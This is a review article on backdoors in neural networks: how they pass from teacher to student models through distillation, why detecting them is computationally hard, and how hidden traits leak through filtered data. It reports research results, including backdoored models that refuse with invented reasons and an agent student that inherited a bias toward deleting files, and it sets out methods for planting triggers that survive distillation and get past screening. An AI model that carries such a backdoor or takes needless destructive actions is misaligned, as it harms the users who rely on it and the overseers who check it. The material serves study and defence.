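# Detecting backdoors in distilled neural networks, and why backdoor detection is computationally hard

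## Backdoors, distillation and the detector's task

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden change that alters the network's behaviour on inputs containing a secret feature, called the trigger, and on almost no others. Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to produce a smaller model that takes less computation to run. Distillation can copy a teacher's backdoor into the student or fail to transfer it, and a student trained for the purpose can help to expose a backdoor in its teacher.

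### The backdoor and its trigger

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated the attack on a road-sign classifier. Their network classified American traffic signs almost as accurately as one without a backdoor, but it classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carried a small sticker. The attacker has two aims, which De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, call effectiveness and stealth. The model must show the bad behaviour when the trigger is present and appear normal otherwise.

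Language models can have the same defect. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer ordinary requests normally but to refuse, always in the same words, when the request contained the rare string "tq". A needless refusal does little harm, but researchers can count it exactly. Similar methods can install more harmful behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made models emit gibberish after a trigger phrase and, in other experiments, comply with harmful requests.

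*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines "almost nowhere else" precisely. A backdoored function f* must differ from the original function f on the trigger, but on an input drawn from a distribution D of ordinary inputs, the two may differ with probability at most ε, the disagreement rate. The rate depends on D, since the trigger tq would turn up every day among people who type it for "thank you". It also depends on which trigger the model has learned, which can be broader than the attacker intended. Some of the models that Sumit and colleagues trained on an appended tq refused 99% of the time when the request ended in another odd pair of letters, such as zx or qv, so their working trigger was close to "any strange ending".

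Backdoors resemble adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool an honestly trained network. Gu and colleagues treat adversarial examples as bugs that nobody planted. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) add that anyone may find and exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas their backdoors can be used only by someone who holds a secret key.

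### Teachers and students

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the term "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities using qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where zᵢ is the logit of class i and T is the temperature, normally set to 1. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but their ratios carry information. For example, a classifier rarely mistakes a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, and far more rarely for a carrot. Raising T increases the small probabilities so that a student network can learn from them.

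In one of their tests, they removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set after they corrected a single number, its bias for the answer "3", which had been too low. This bears directly on backdoors because it shows that a student can acquire its teacher's behaviour on kinds of input that were absent from its own training data.

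At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token, or word fragment, in its vocabulary. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) distinguishes two ways of training a student to imitate these predictions. In logit distillation, which the paper calls word-level, the student minimises −Σₖ q(k) log p(k) at each position, where q(k) is the teacher's probability for token k and p(k) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two distributions match. In sequence distillation, the teacher writes complete answers and the student trains on them as if people had written them. This text records which token the teacher produced at each position, but not the probabilities it gave the other tokens.

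Suppose the teacher has the tq backdoor and no prompt in the distillation data contains tq. The teacher's written answers will include no backdoor refusals, so sequence distillation gives the student little to copy. The teacher's probabilities may still lean slightly towards the apology, and logit distillation can pass that lean on. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found that refusal backdoors transferred substantially through logits and hardly at all through text. Distillation is common practice, and the developers of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 all used it to make or improve smaller models.

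### How a distilled model comes to have a backdoor

The teacher may already contain a backdoor before distillation begins. Anyone can upload a model to a sharing platform, and De Muri and colleagues consider a user who takes a teacher from such a source but keeps full control of the distillation. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) likewise assumes, for image classifiers, that the attacker controls all of the teacher's training but none of the student's, which uses clean data. The attacker therefore needs a trigger that will survive distillation by someone else. Attackers usually build it from material that the clean data already contain, such as several common words that rarely occur together.

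Even with a clean teacher, the student can acquire a backdoor if the attacker poisons the distillation data. Simply pasting a white square on a picture of a deer and labelling it "frog" tends to fail, because the clean teacher still classifies the picture as a deer and so steers the student towards the right answer. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) first altered the deer pictures, almost imperceptibly, until the clean teacher classified them as frogs. They then added the square and kept only the pictures that the teacher still misclassified. Because the teacher's output now matched the "frog" label, the student learned to associate the square with frogs.

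With text, poisoned training data may be enough to create a backdoor even without a teacher. Sumit and colleagues put tq into 150 of 3,000 training prompts and trained some students on human-written answers, replacing the answers to those 150 prompts with the fixed refusal. Students from the Llama and Gemma families acquired the backdoor when tq was at the end of the prompt. From the outside, such a student looks much like one that inherited its backdoor from a teacher. Souly and colleagues found that just 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters during initial training. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

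In other cases, the user never trains the student. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who sends a network's specification to an outside trainer, gets the finished weights back and accepts them if they score well enough on held-out data. The trainer may poison the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that buys a loan classifier from a firm called Snoogle. Snoogle then sells loan applicants a private service that tells them how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves the loan. Snoogle has the most freedom of all these attackers, and the strongest impossibility theorems concern firms like it. Those theorems apply whether or not the firm made its model by distillation.

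### Why ordinary testing misses it

Let ε be one in a billion, and let the bank try a million inputs drawn at random from D. Each test misses the backdoor with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹, so the chance that at least one test hits it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. An even chance of a hit would take some 690 million tests, and a 95% chance about three billion.

A test input that triggers the backdoor helps the detector only if someone notices it. If an attacker settled for an ε of one in a thousand, a test set of 10,000 would contain about ten such inputs. But if the classifier errs on 5% of inputs anyway, those ten would be hard to distinguish from some 500 ordinary mistakes. The attacker knows the trigger and can use it at will, however rare it is under D.

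A tester who can choose the inputs, and who guesses that the trigger is a pair of lower-case letters at the end of the prompt, could find tq in at most 676 attempts. If the trigger were eight random lower-case letters, the search could take up to about 209 billion attempts, although the attacker would have to type only six more letters.

### What a detector has to do, and with what

In static detection, the detector receives a model, such as the tq model, and must decide whether it has a backdoor without a suspicious input to examine. In run-time detection, the detector receives the model together with one input, such as a request ending in tq, and must decide whether that input triggers a backdoor. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, an essay comparing backdoors with AI systems that behave well in training in order to misbehave later, calls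 these tasks static and dynamic detection.

The run-time detector does not need to find the trigger, because the attacker eventually delivers it. But it has to work on every input while the model is in use, and a false alarm interrupts a real user. Christiano and colleagues argue that run-time detection is enough when the attacker can modify the model only once, because the defender in effect moves last.

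A third task is removal, which does not require deciding whether the model has a backdoor. The defender processes the model or its inputs so that any backdoor would stop working. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues average a model's outputs over many slightly blurred copies of the input. The defender must also show that the model still performs its intended task well, because destroying everything the model learned would remove a backdoor too. Even if a backdoor is provably undetectable, it may still be possible to remove it.

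The difficulty of each job depends on the detector's access to the model. A black-box detector can only submit inputs and read outputs, while a white-box detector sees the model's full description, including its weights. Anyone who holds the weights can also run the model, so a white-box detector can do everything a black-box detector can. A proof that white-box detectors fail is therefore stronger than a proof that black-box detectors fail, while a detection method that needs only black-box access is more widely useful. Security researchers often use the same terms for the attacker's access, and De Muri and colleagues use them for what the student's trainer obtains from the teacher, which may be text alone, logits ("grey-box") or internal features. Goldwasser and colleagues apply them to the detector, which is the sense that detection theorems require.

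### What it means for detection to be hard

A tester with unlimited time could run the tq model on every prompt up to some length, so the hardness theorems concern what an algorithm can do in feasible time. Computer scientists usually idealise this by calling an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n. An algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them for n = 100. Trying every trigger of n bits takes 2ⁿ attempts, which for n = 100 is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion attempts a second, the search would last forty trillion years. The idealisation is imperfect, because an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but is useless, and an exponential search can be practical when n is small. The theorems describe how difficulty grows with n, and they give no guarantee for a particular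 model of a particular size.

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell a sample of one from a sample of the other noticeably better than by guessing. If a fair coin decides whether an honest trainer or an attacker produces a model, a detector that guesses which one did will be right half the time. The detector's advantage is the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones. Indistinguishability requires this advantage to shrink, as n grows, faster than one divided by any power of n. This is a demanding requirement for the attacker, because an efficient detector that flagged 51% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones at every n would refute the claim of indistinguishability, even though it would be useless to a bank.

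Nobody has proved unconditionally that backdoor detection is computationally hard, and such a proof would settle famous open questions in the theory of computation. The existing proofs are conditional. They show how to turn a successful detector into an efficient algorithm for a mathematical problem that researchers have long failed to solve efficiently. How much such a proof should reassure or worry us depends on the problem and the sense in which it is hard.

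A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, even though most instances may be easy. It is hard on average if efficient algorithms fail on instances drawn at random. An attacker needs average-case hardness because the attacker draws a secret key at random and needs the resulting instance to be hard.

Goldwasser and colleagues base one of their backdoors on lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one of the problems is to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points. Earlier work had shown that an algorithm that succeeds on certain random instances would yield a quantum algorithm for even the hardest lattices. They therefore need to assume only that the problems are hard in the worst case, which is a weaker and so safer assumption than hardness on random instances. Another of their backdoors depends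 on the planted clique problem, which is to find, in a random network of acquaintances, a hidden group whose members all know one another. For that backdoor, they have to assume directly that random instances are hard.

Theorists also use "worst case" to describe the attacker. When the Alignment Research Center calls detection infeasible "under worst-case assumptions", it requires the detector to withstand the attacker's best possible strategy. Even if no efficient detector works in general, a detector could still catch every backdoor that anyone has planted in practice so far.

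### Three questions to ask of a result

Results on backdoor detection often seem to contradict one another because they address different problems. These problems differ first in what the detector is given. It may be able to query the model or inspect its weights, and it may also have a suspicious input, a second model presumed clean, or a record of the training. A little extra information can make detection easy. For example, the Alignment Research Center points out that its construction for hiding a backdoor uses a secret key, and that a defender who obtained the key could easily detect the backdoor.

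Whether defence is possible depends on what the attacker may choose. If the attacker picks the original function, the backdoored function and the trigger together, no run-time detector can in general do better than chance, because the attacker can take two functions that differ on a single input, and nothing marks either one as the original. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the trigger to be chosen at random, after the attacker has fixed the original function and before the attacker produces the backdoored one. This makes defence possible for some classes of function.

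Finally, a result may depend on assumptions about the difficulty of a mathematical problem, the size of ε or the attacker's behaviour. The blurring defence of Goldwasser and colleagues assumes a limit on how much the attacker will alter an input. An attacker who learns how much noise the defender adds can plan a larger alteration, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

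## How backdoors pass from teacher to student

A student can learn to respond to a trigger only if its training signal contains some trace of the trigger's effect. The trace is obvious when the distillation prompts contain the trigger and the teacher responds to it. It can also be the slight bias, mentioned earlier, in the teacher's probabilities on prompts without the trigger.

### Why logits carry more than text

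In logit distillation, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logit for token k is p(k) − q(k), the student's probability for that token minus the teacher's. Training therefore raises the student's probability for a token wherever the teacher's is higher, even if both are tiny. Suppose a clean teacher opens its answer to an ordinary prompt with "Sorry" 0.1% of the time, and a backdoor raises this to 0.2%. Under logit distillation, every prompt pushes the student towards 0.2%. Under sequence distillation, 3,000 prompts would yield about six answers that open with "Sorry" instead of three, a difference that chance alone can produce. With 4.5 million prompts, there would be about 9,000 instead of 4,500, which chance could not explain. At temperature 1, training on sampled text pushes the student in the same direction and by the same amount on average as training on logits,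 but with far more noise.

To acquire the backdoor, a student must learn when to apologise, not just apologise more often. If the trigger consists of ordinary words, the teacher may be more likely to refuse whenever one of them appears, and the student can learn the connection from those prompts. If the teacher and student started from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher on any text may also move the student's weights towards the teacher's, which may transfer the backdoor.

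### Refusal backdoors in Qwen and Gemma models

Mansurov and colleagues compared text and logits using the same teachers and prompts. Their teachers were a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma 4 model that they label Gemma-4B. They fine-tuned each on about 1,000 instructions, half of which paired a trigger with a fixed refusal. The triggers were the invented word BadMagic, the numbers 86465 and 19152, and a composite of the common words "name", "difference" and "many", scattered through the prompt. The fine-tuned teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts and at most 5.5% of clean ones. Each teacher had two students, one starting from the teacher's own base model and one smaller.

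The distillation data were either 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, or 3,000 requests to continue a list of numbers. With each kind of data, some students were trained on the teacher's sampled answers and others were trained to match its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. The students' training data contained no examples of the backdoor. A separate language model classified each response as a refusal or not, matching human labels on 98% of a sample of 50.

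Share of triggered prompts that each student refused (%), from Mansurov and colleagues:

| Student | Trigger | Base model | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | Dolly, text | Dolly, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | BadMagic | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| | Composite | 0.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| | 86465 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| | 19152 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 17.0 |
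| Qwen3-0.6B | BadMagic | 0.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| | Composite | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| | 86465 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| | 19152 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-4B | BadMagic | 4.0 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 41.5 |
| | Composite | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| | 86465 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 44.0 |
| | 19152 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 46.0 |
| Gemma-2B | BadMagic | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 17.0 |
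| | Composite | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |
| | 86465 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 27.0 |
| | 19152 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 22.5 |
| Average | | 2.19 | 2.12 | 9.91 | 1.31 | 31.03 |

Students trained on text refused 1.72% of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the base models, while students trained on logits refused 20.47%. The highest rate for any combination of student, trigger and data was 85.5%, but half of the students trained on Dolly logits refused fewer than 20% of triggered prompts.

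The choice of data affected transfer, as did the choice of logits. On Dolly, the composite trigger of common words transferred best to every student. On number lists, it left both Gemma students near their base rates, while the numerical trigger 86465 reached 35.0% in the larger one. This suggests that a backdoor passes more easily when the trigger resembles the distillation text, although the pattern was weaker in the Qwen students. On Dolly logits, the larger student acquired more of the backdoor than the smaller one under every trigger. The larger student shared the teacher's starting weights, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of shared weights.

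The students refused in their own words, sometimes with an invented reason, such as that BadMagic is not valid SQL or that 19152 might be a mistyped year. An auditor could easily mistake such replies for sensible checks on the input. None of the students reproduced the teacher's fixed refusal word for word, so a search for that sentence would have found a transfer rate of zero.

These replies also complicate the measurement, because a stray word can make a prompt ungrammatical, and a model might refuse it for that reason alone. But the base models and nearly all the students trained on text answered the same prompts. A student trained on a clean teacher's logits would have been a closer comparison, but Mansurov and colleagues describe using that control only in their experiments on benchmark knowledge. They also ran most configurations only once.

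Their probability measurements suggest that the backdoor may have partly passed to the text-trained students, despite the near-zero refusal rate. Before distillation, Gemma-4B gave each token of the fixed refusal a typical probability of about 4% on triggered prompts. This rose to about 25% after training on the teacher's Dolly answers, and to about 56% after training on the logits. Some of the increase may come from training on Dolly in general.

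### Why benchmark knowledge passed through text

The same students did learn other things from text. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and GPQA, and distilled them on material that contained no benchmark questions. Qwen3-0.6B's score on ARC-Challenge rose from 50.0% to 57.3% after training on the teacher's Dolly answers, and to 56.3% after training on its number lists. With a clean teacher, it scored 49.2% and 47.4%, respectively.

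The GPQA results are weaker evidence. Scores rose by about five points on average with Dolly text, which is only about ten of the test's 198 questions. The GPQA teachers had also trained on those same questions, whereas the ARC teachers had trained on separate ones. The Gemma students hardly improved on ARC, where the larger one had started at 89%.

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how widely each change affects the teacher's output. Benchmark training shifts the teacher's probabilities at many positions in ordinary text, so even a modest sample contains evidence of the shift. A backdoor leaves the output almost unchanged wherever the trigger is absent.

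If text carries the same signal as logits with more noise, a much larger sample should let some backdoors through. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used number sequences to distill a teacher that answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name into a student with the same base model. With logits and 90,000 sequences, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. They also obtained some transfer from sampled numbers alone, using 4.5 million sequences, 1,500 times as many as Mansurov and colleagues had used. They built the teacher and trained the student differently from Mansurov and colleagues, so the quantity of data may not be the whole explanation.

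### The frequency of the trigger's words

Distilling through logits does not guarantee that a backdoor transfers either. De Muri and colleagues (ICLR 2026) studied six existing backdoors in Llama 2 models, each of which made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They distilled these teachers through logits on the Alpaca instruction dataset and tested the students on 300 harmful requests. With the trigger present, the students complied between 0.7% and 5.7% of the time. For three backdoors, adding the trigger did not raise the rate.

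Five of those teachers had weak backdoors, which succeeded on only 10% to 37% of triggered requests, so their students had less to learn. A weak backdoor can't explain the sixth failure, because that teacher complied with 93.3% of triggered requests and its student with only 2.0%. De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to the triggers' words, which occurred in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. Attackers choose rare words so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, but rare words also leave little trace of the backdoor in the distillation data.

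They then tested triggers made of words that are common individually but seldom occur together. A Llama 3.1 teacher with 8 billion parameters passed such a backdoor to a 3-billion-parameter student through distillation on the Alpaca dataset. The student complied with 23.9% of harmful requests with the trigger and 1.9% of those without it. When the backdoor instead made the model answer in French, the student did so on 62.8% of triggered prompts. With other data and triggers, compliance with triggered harmful requests reached about 60%.

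To test this explanation, the researchers removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the trigger's words, then restored them in stages. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more instructions. Most of the effect came from instructions containing just one of the words, which suggests that the teacher had learned to behave slightly worse in response to each word separately. More frequent words generally transferred better, but no single rule for choosing trigger words worked best on every dataset.

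Their results for other model families need more careful interpretation, because a general loss of safety training can also produce a high success rate. The following table compares the student's behaviour on triggered and clean prompts.

| Teacher and student | Harmful compliance with trigger | Harmful compliance without | French with trigger | French without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
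| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 5.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 21.1% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The trigger did not make the Mistral student comply with harmful requests more often, so the student acquired unsafe behaviour but not the backdoor. The French backdoor did pass to Mistral, as strongly as it passed between two copies of Llama 2. A backdoor can therefore pass without a shared starting point when the trigger's words are frequent in the data.

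### When the prompts contain the trigger

The advantage of logits nearly disappears if a few distillation prompts contain the whole trigger. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, included it in 2% of prompts. Their teacher, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, gave harmful answers when a particular uncommon word appeared, and their student was the same size. The backdoor then succeeded on 56.7% of triggered prompts after sequence distillation and 61.7% after logit distillation, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The student could learn the backdoor from text because the teacher's written answers now displayed it.

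The backdoor transferred more strongly under on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at every position. The student's success rate was 89.2% on triggered prompts and 15.8% on clean ones. When Fu and colleagues kept the same loss function but used answers the teacher had written beforehand, success on triggered prompts fell to 53.3%. Training on the student's own answers therefore seems to account for much of the increase. The backdoor still passed when the researchers discarded every harmful answer the student wrote during training, so the student was not simply reinforcing its own harmful answers.

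Fu and colleagues tested the mechanism directly by averaging the teacher's log-probabilities for matched prompts with and without the trigger, then using the average as the target for both. This removed the difference between the two targets but kept what they had in common. The student then behaved almost identically on triggered and clean prompts. The backdoor also weakened when they kept the size of the difference in the teacher's log-probabilities but reversed its direction for half of the pairs. To learn the backdoor, the student needs a consistent association between the trigger and the change in the teacher's probabilities.

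### Image classifiers

Research on image classifiers found a similar dependence on the data, with some exceptions. In *INK* (2023), four standard backdoors mostly failed to survive distillation, but one whose trigger used natural image features survived. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* states as a general rule that transfer succeeds only when the trigger occurs naturally in the distillation data, and that distillation inevitably erases artificial patterns.

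That rule is too strong. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) distilled students from backdoored teachers, using clean images that the attacker had never seen. Their "weak" triggers were faint changes that barely affect a clean classifier. Under ordinary logit distillation on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, students of three designs assigned between 93% and 99% of triggered images to the attacker's class. Even a plain white square, an obviously artificial trigger, worked on 75% of images. A student can evidently learn to respond to a trigger it has never seen, much as Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise threes without seeing any.

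Transfer depended heavily on how the teacher had learned its backdoor. Wang and Zhao compared teachers that differed only in the size of the steps during the final fine-tuning. With large steps, the trigger worked on all the pictures shown to the teacher but on only 3.6% of those shown to its student. With much smaller steps, it worked on 99.9% for the teacher and 97.4% for the student. They suppose that large steps confine the backdoor to triggered images, whereas small ones spread its influence into the teacher's output on clean images. This wider influence also reduced the teacher's accuracy on clean images from 91.2% to 87.2%.

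Wang and Zhao also question some earlier claims of transfer. When they re-created one earlier attack, its trigger fooled a clean CIFAR-10 teacher 94% of the time and also fooled clean students. A student that responds to such a trigger need not have inherited a backdoor. In *Taught Well Learned Ill* (NeurIPS 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues report that a teacher can appear clean even on triggered inputs while its students do not. Wang and Zhao attribute this result, too, to triggers that fool clean models.

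When the teacher is clean but the attacker has poisoned the distillation data, the attack's success depends on how closely the student follows the teacher. Ma and colleagues varied the weight that training gave to the teacher's output relative to the data's labels. On CIFAR-10, ordinary poisoning almost always succeeded when the student learned from the labels alone, and almost never when it learned from the teacher's output alone. The researchers' altered deer pictures, which the clean teacher itself misclassified, kept the success rate above roughly 80% at every weighting.

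That attack needed little poisoned data. When Ma and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the deer pictures, which is 1% of the whole training set, the trigger still worked about 75% of the time. Shrinking the student from 11 million parameters to 3 million left the success rate at 99% or more, so a compact student is not safer merely because of its size. However, they tested only one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, deer and frog.

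### Does distillation clean a model?

There is some evidence that distillation removes backdoors. It removed nearly all of the strongest of the six backdoors that De Muri and colleagues first tested, and in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, sequence distillation kept refusal rates at the base level for every trigger. But in both cases the trigger was rare or absent in the distillation data. A user who does not know the trigger cannot check how often it appears in that data, and an attacker who anticipates distillation can choose a trigger that appears often. Some defenders use specially designed forms of distillation to remove backdoors, but ordinary distillation from an untrusted teacher offers no comparable assurance.

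Training on text alone is safer when the user has a choice, but it gives up information that makes logit distillation useful. The evidence for its safety also comes from small samples, as Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 examples in each experiment. If the reasoning about noise above is right, the protection will weaken as the sample grows.

The models were also small. The teachers in Mansurov and colleagues' backdoor experiments had only a few billion parameters, and the largest in De Muri and colleagues' had 8 billion. Fu and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, but some of their prompts contained the trigger. None of these experiments shows whether a backdoor with a rare trigger would pass to a student that a much larger teacher trains on millions of clean examples. A larger teacher might confine its backdoor more precisely to the trigger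 and so leave less of a trace, or a larger student might learn from fainter traces.

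## What screening the distillation data can catch

A developer who distrusts a teacher can read its outputs and discard anything suspicious before training a student on them. This can work when the backdoor is visible in the data. For example, Fu and colleagues put the trigger in 2% of their prompts, and a reader or an automatic classifier could have picked out the teacher's harmful answers. But several experiments have found that some properties can pass from teacher to student through text that shows no sign of them, and screening fails in those cases.

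### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers, which it did with sequences such as 285, 574, 384. They kept only replies that matched a strict numerical format and trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on them. The student also came to prefer owls. According to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* that April, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

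A teacher that gave harmful answers also transmitted this tendency through number lists, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It did the same through worked solutions to maths problems, which they had filtered to keep only correct and harmless reasoning.

Cloud and colleagues then tried to find the traits in the data. Language model classifiers could not detect them reliably, and neither could a model given the examples in its prompt. The researchers also read many examples and found nothing.

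The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same limit with a different trait. Training on unrelated answers from a Qwen teacher that excelled at counting letters raised a Qwen student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

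Using a different base model is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may not prevent all transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in initial weights, architecture, size and training text.

### Why the content of the data may not matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain these results. Suppose that a teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and that training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, taken at θ₀ for some input x. The argument is simplest for a student that minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

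1. Because d is small, the teacher's output on x differs from the student's by about Jd.
2. The gradient of the student's loss is therefore about −JᵀJd.
3. A step of gradient descent, with step size α, moves the student's weights by s = αJᵀJd.
4. The dot product of the two movements is d·s = α dᵀJᵀJd = α‖Jd‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so a small step never takes the student away from the teacher for any input x, whether it is a question about owls, a list of numbers or random noise. The product is zero only if, to a first approximation, the teacher's training didn't change its output on x. If the two models start from different weights, step 1 fails, because their outputs differ for reasons unrelated to what the teacher has learned.

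A student can move closer to its teacher overall without acquiring all of the teacher's behaviours. For example, suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the student starting at (0, 0) and the teacher at (1, 1). If the only training input is (2, −1), the teacher outputs 1, and the student's weights move in the direction (2, −1). A small step in that direction brings the student closer to the teacher but moves w₂ away from the teacher's value, so if w₂ controlled a backdoor, the student would be moving away from the backdoor.

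The theorem also covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether they do, using an experiment that Cloud and colleagues devised. Their network had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs, using only images of random noise.

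Over 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's update with the update that would have improved its digit recognition. The two updates pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical in direction. When the researchers removed the shared component from each update, the student matched the three outputs as well as before but its accuracy fell to 10%, which showed that this very weak but persistent alignment had produced the whole effect.

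Removing that component required labelled digits, so a defender could use the method only against a trait they already knew about. Another defence did not need this knowledge. It used a penalty to keep the student's outputs close to their original values early in training, but reduced accuracy only to 49%.

### An agent that learned to delete files

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) used more realistic training data than number lists. They studied AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, such as dealing with a spam account. This model, the teacher, then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories or generating reports.

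A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including forms of "delete", "remove", "wipe" and "clean". The researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on the remaining plans, then gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, for which it could choose either destructive tools or milder ones like archiving.

They used two control students. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, with a reversible action in place of each deletion. The researchers also ran a version in which the agent's actions took effect and it could investigate first, over up to eight turns.

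| Model | Destructive action first, single turn | Destructive action first, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls matter because some of the single-turn increase came from training on short plans rather than from a preference for deletion. This training taught students to commit to an action immediately, and sometimes the action was destructive. When the agents could investigate first, both control students chose destructive actions almost as rarely as the original model, while the deletion teacher's student still chose them far more often.

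The size of the effect is uncertain. Three training runs gave single-turn rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, and Dang and colleagues say that an earlier evaluation on only 20 tasks showed larger effects. Their test of transfer from Llama to Qwen gave 25.5% against a baseline of 16.2%, but one of its three students fell well below the baseline. They do not report a format-matched control for that pair, so the result is weak evidence that the bias can cross between model families.

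A second screen used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had correctly classified eight test cases, to check the plans for any hint of destructive intent. It removed one plan out of 1,200. The average rate for students trained on the remaining data was 41.8%, no lower than before.

The filter may even have helped transmit the bias. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's plans, depending on the run, and some prompts lost all their plans. Which prompts survived could then have carried information about the teacher, even though each surviving plan was harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because the bias also transferred in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data.

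The high rejection rate was a warning, because the same filter rejected at most three of the 400 plans from either control teacher. A developer who counted the rejected plans before discarding them would have had good reason to distrust this teacher.

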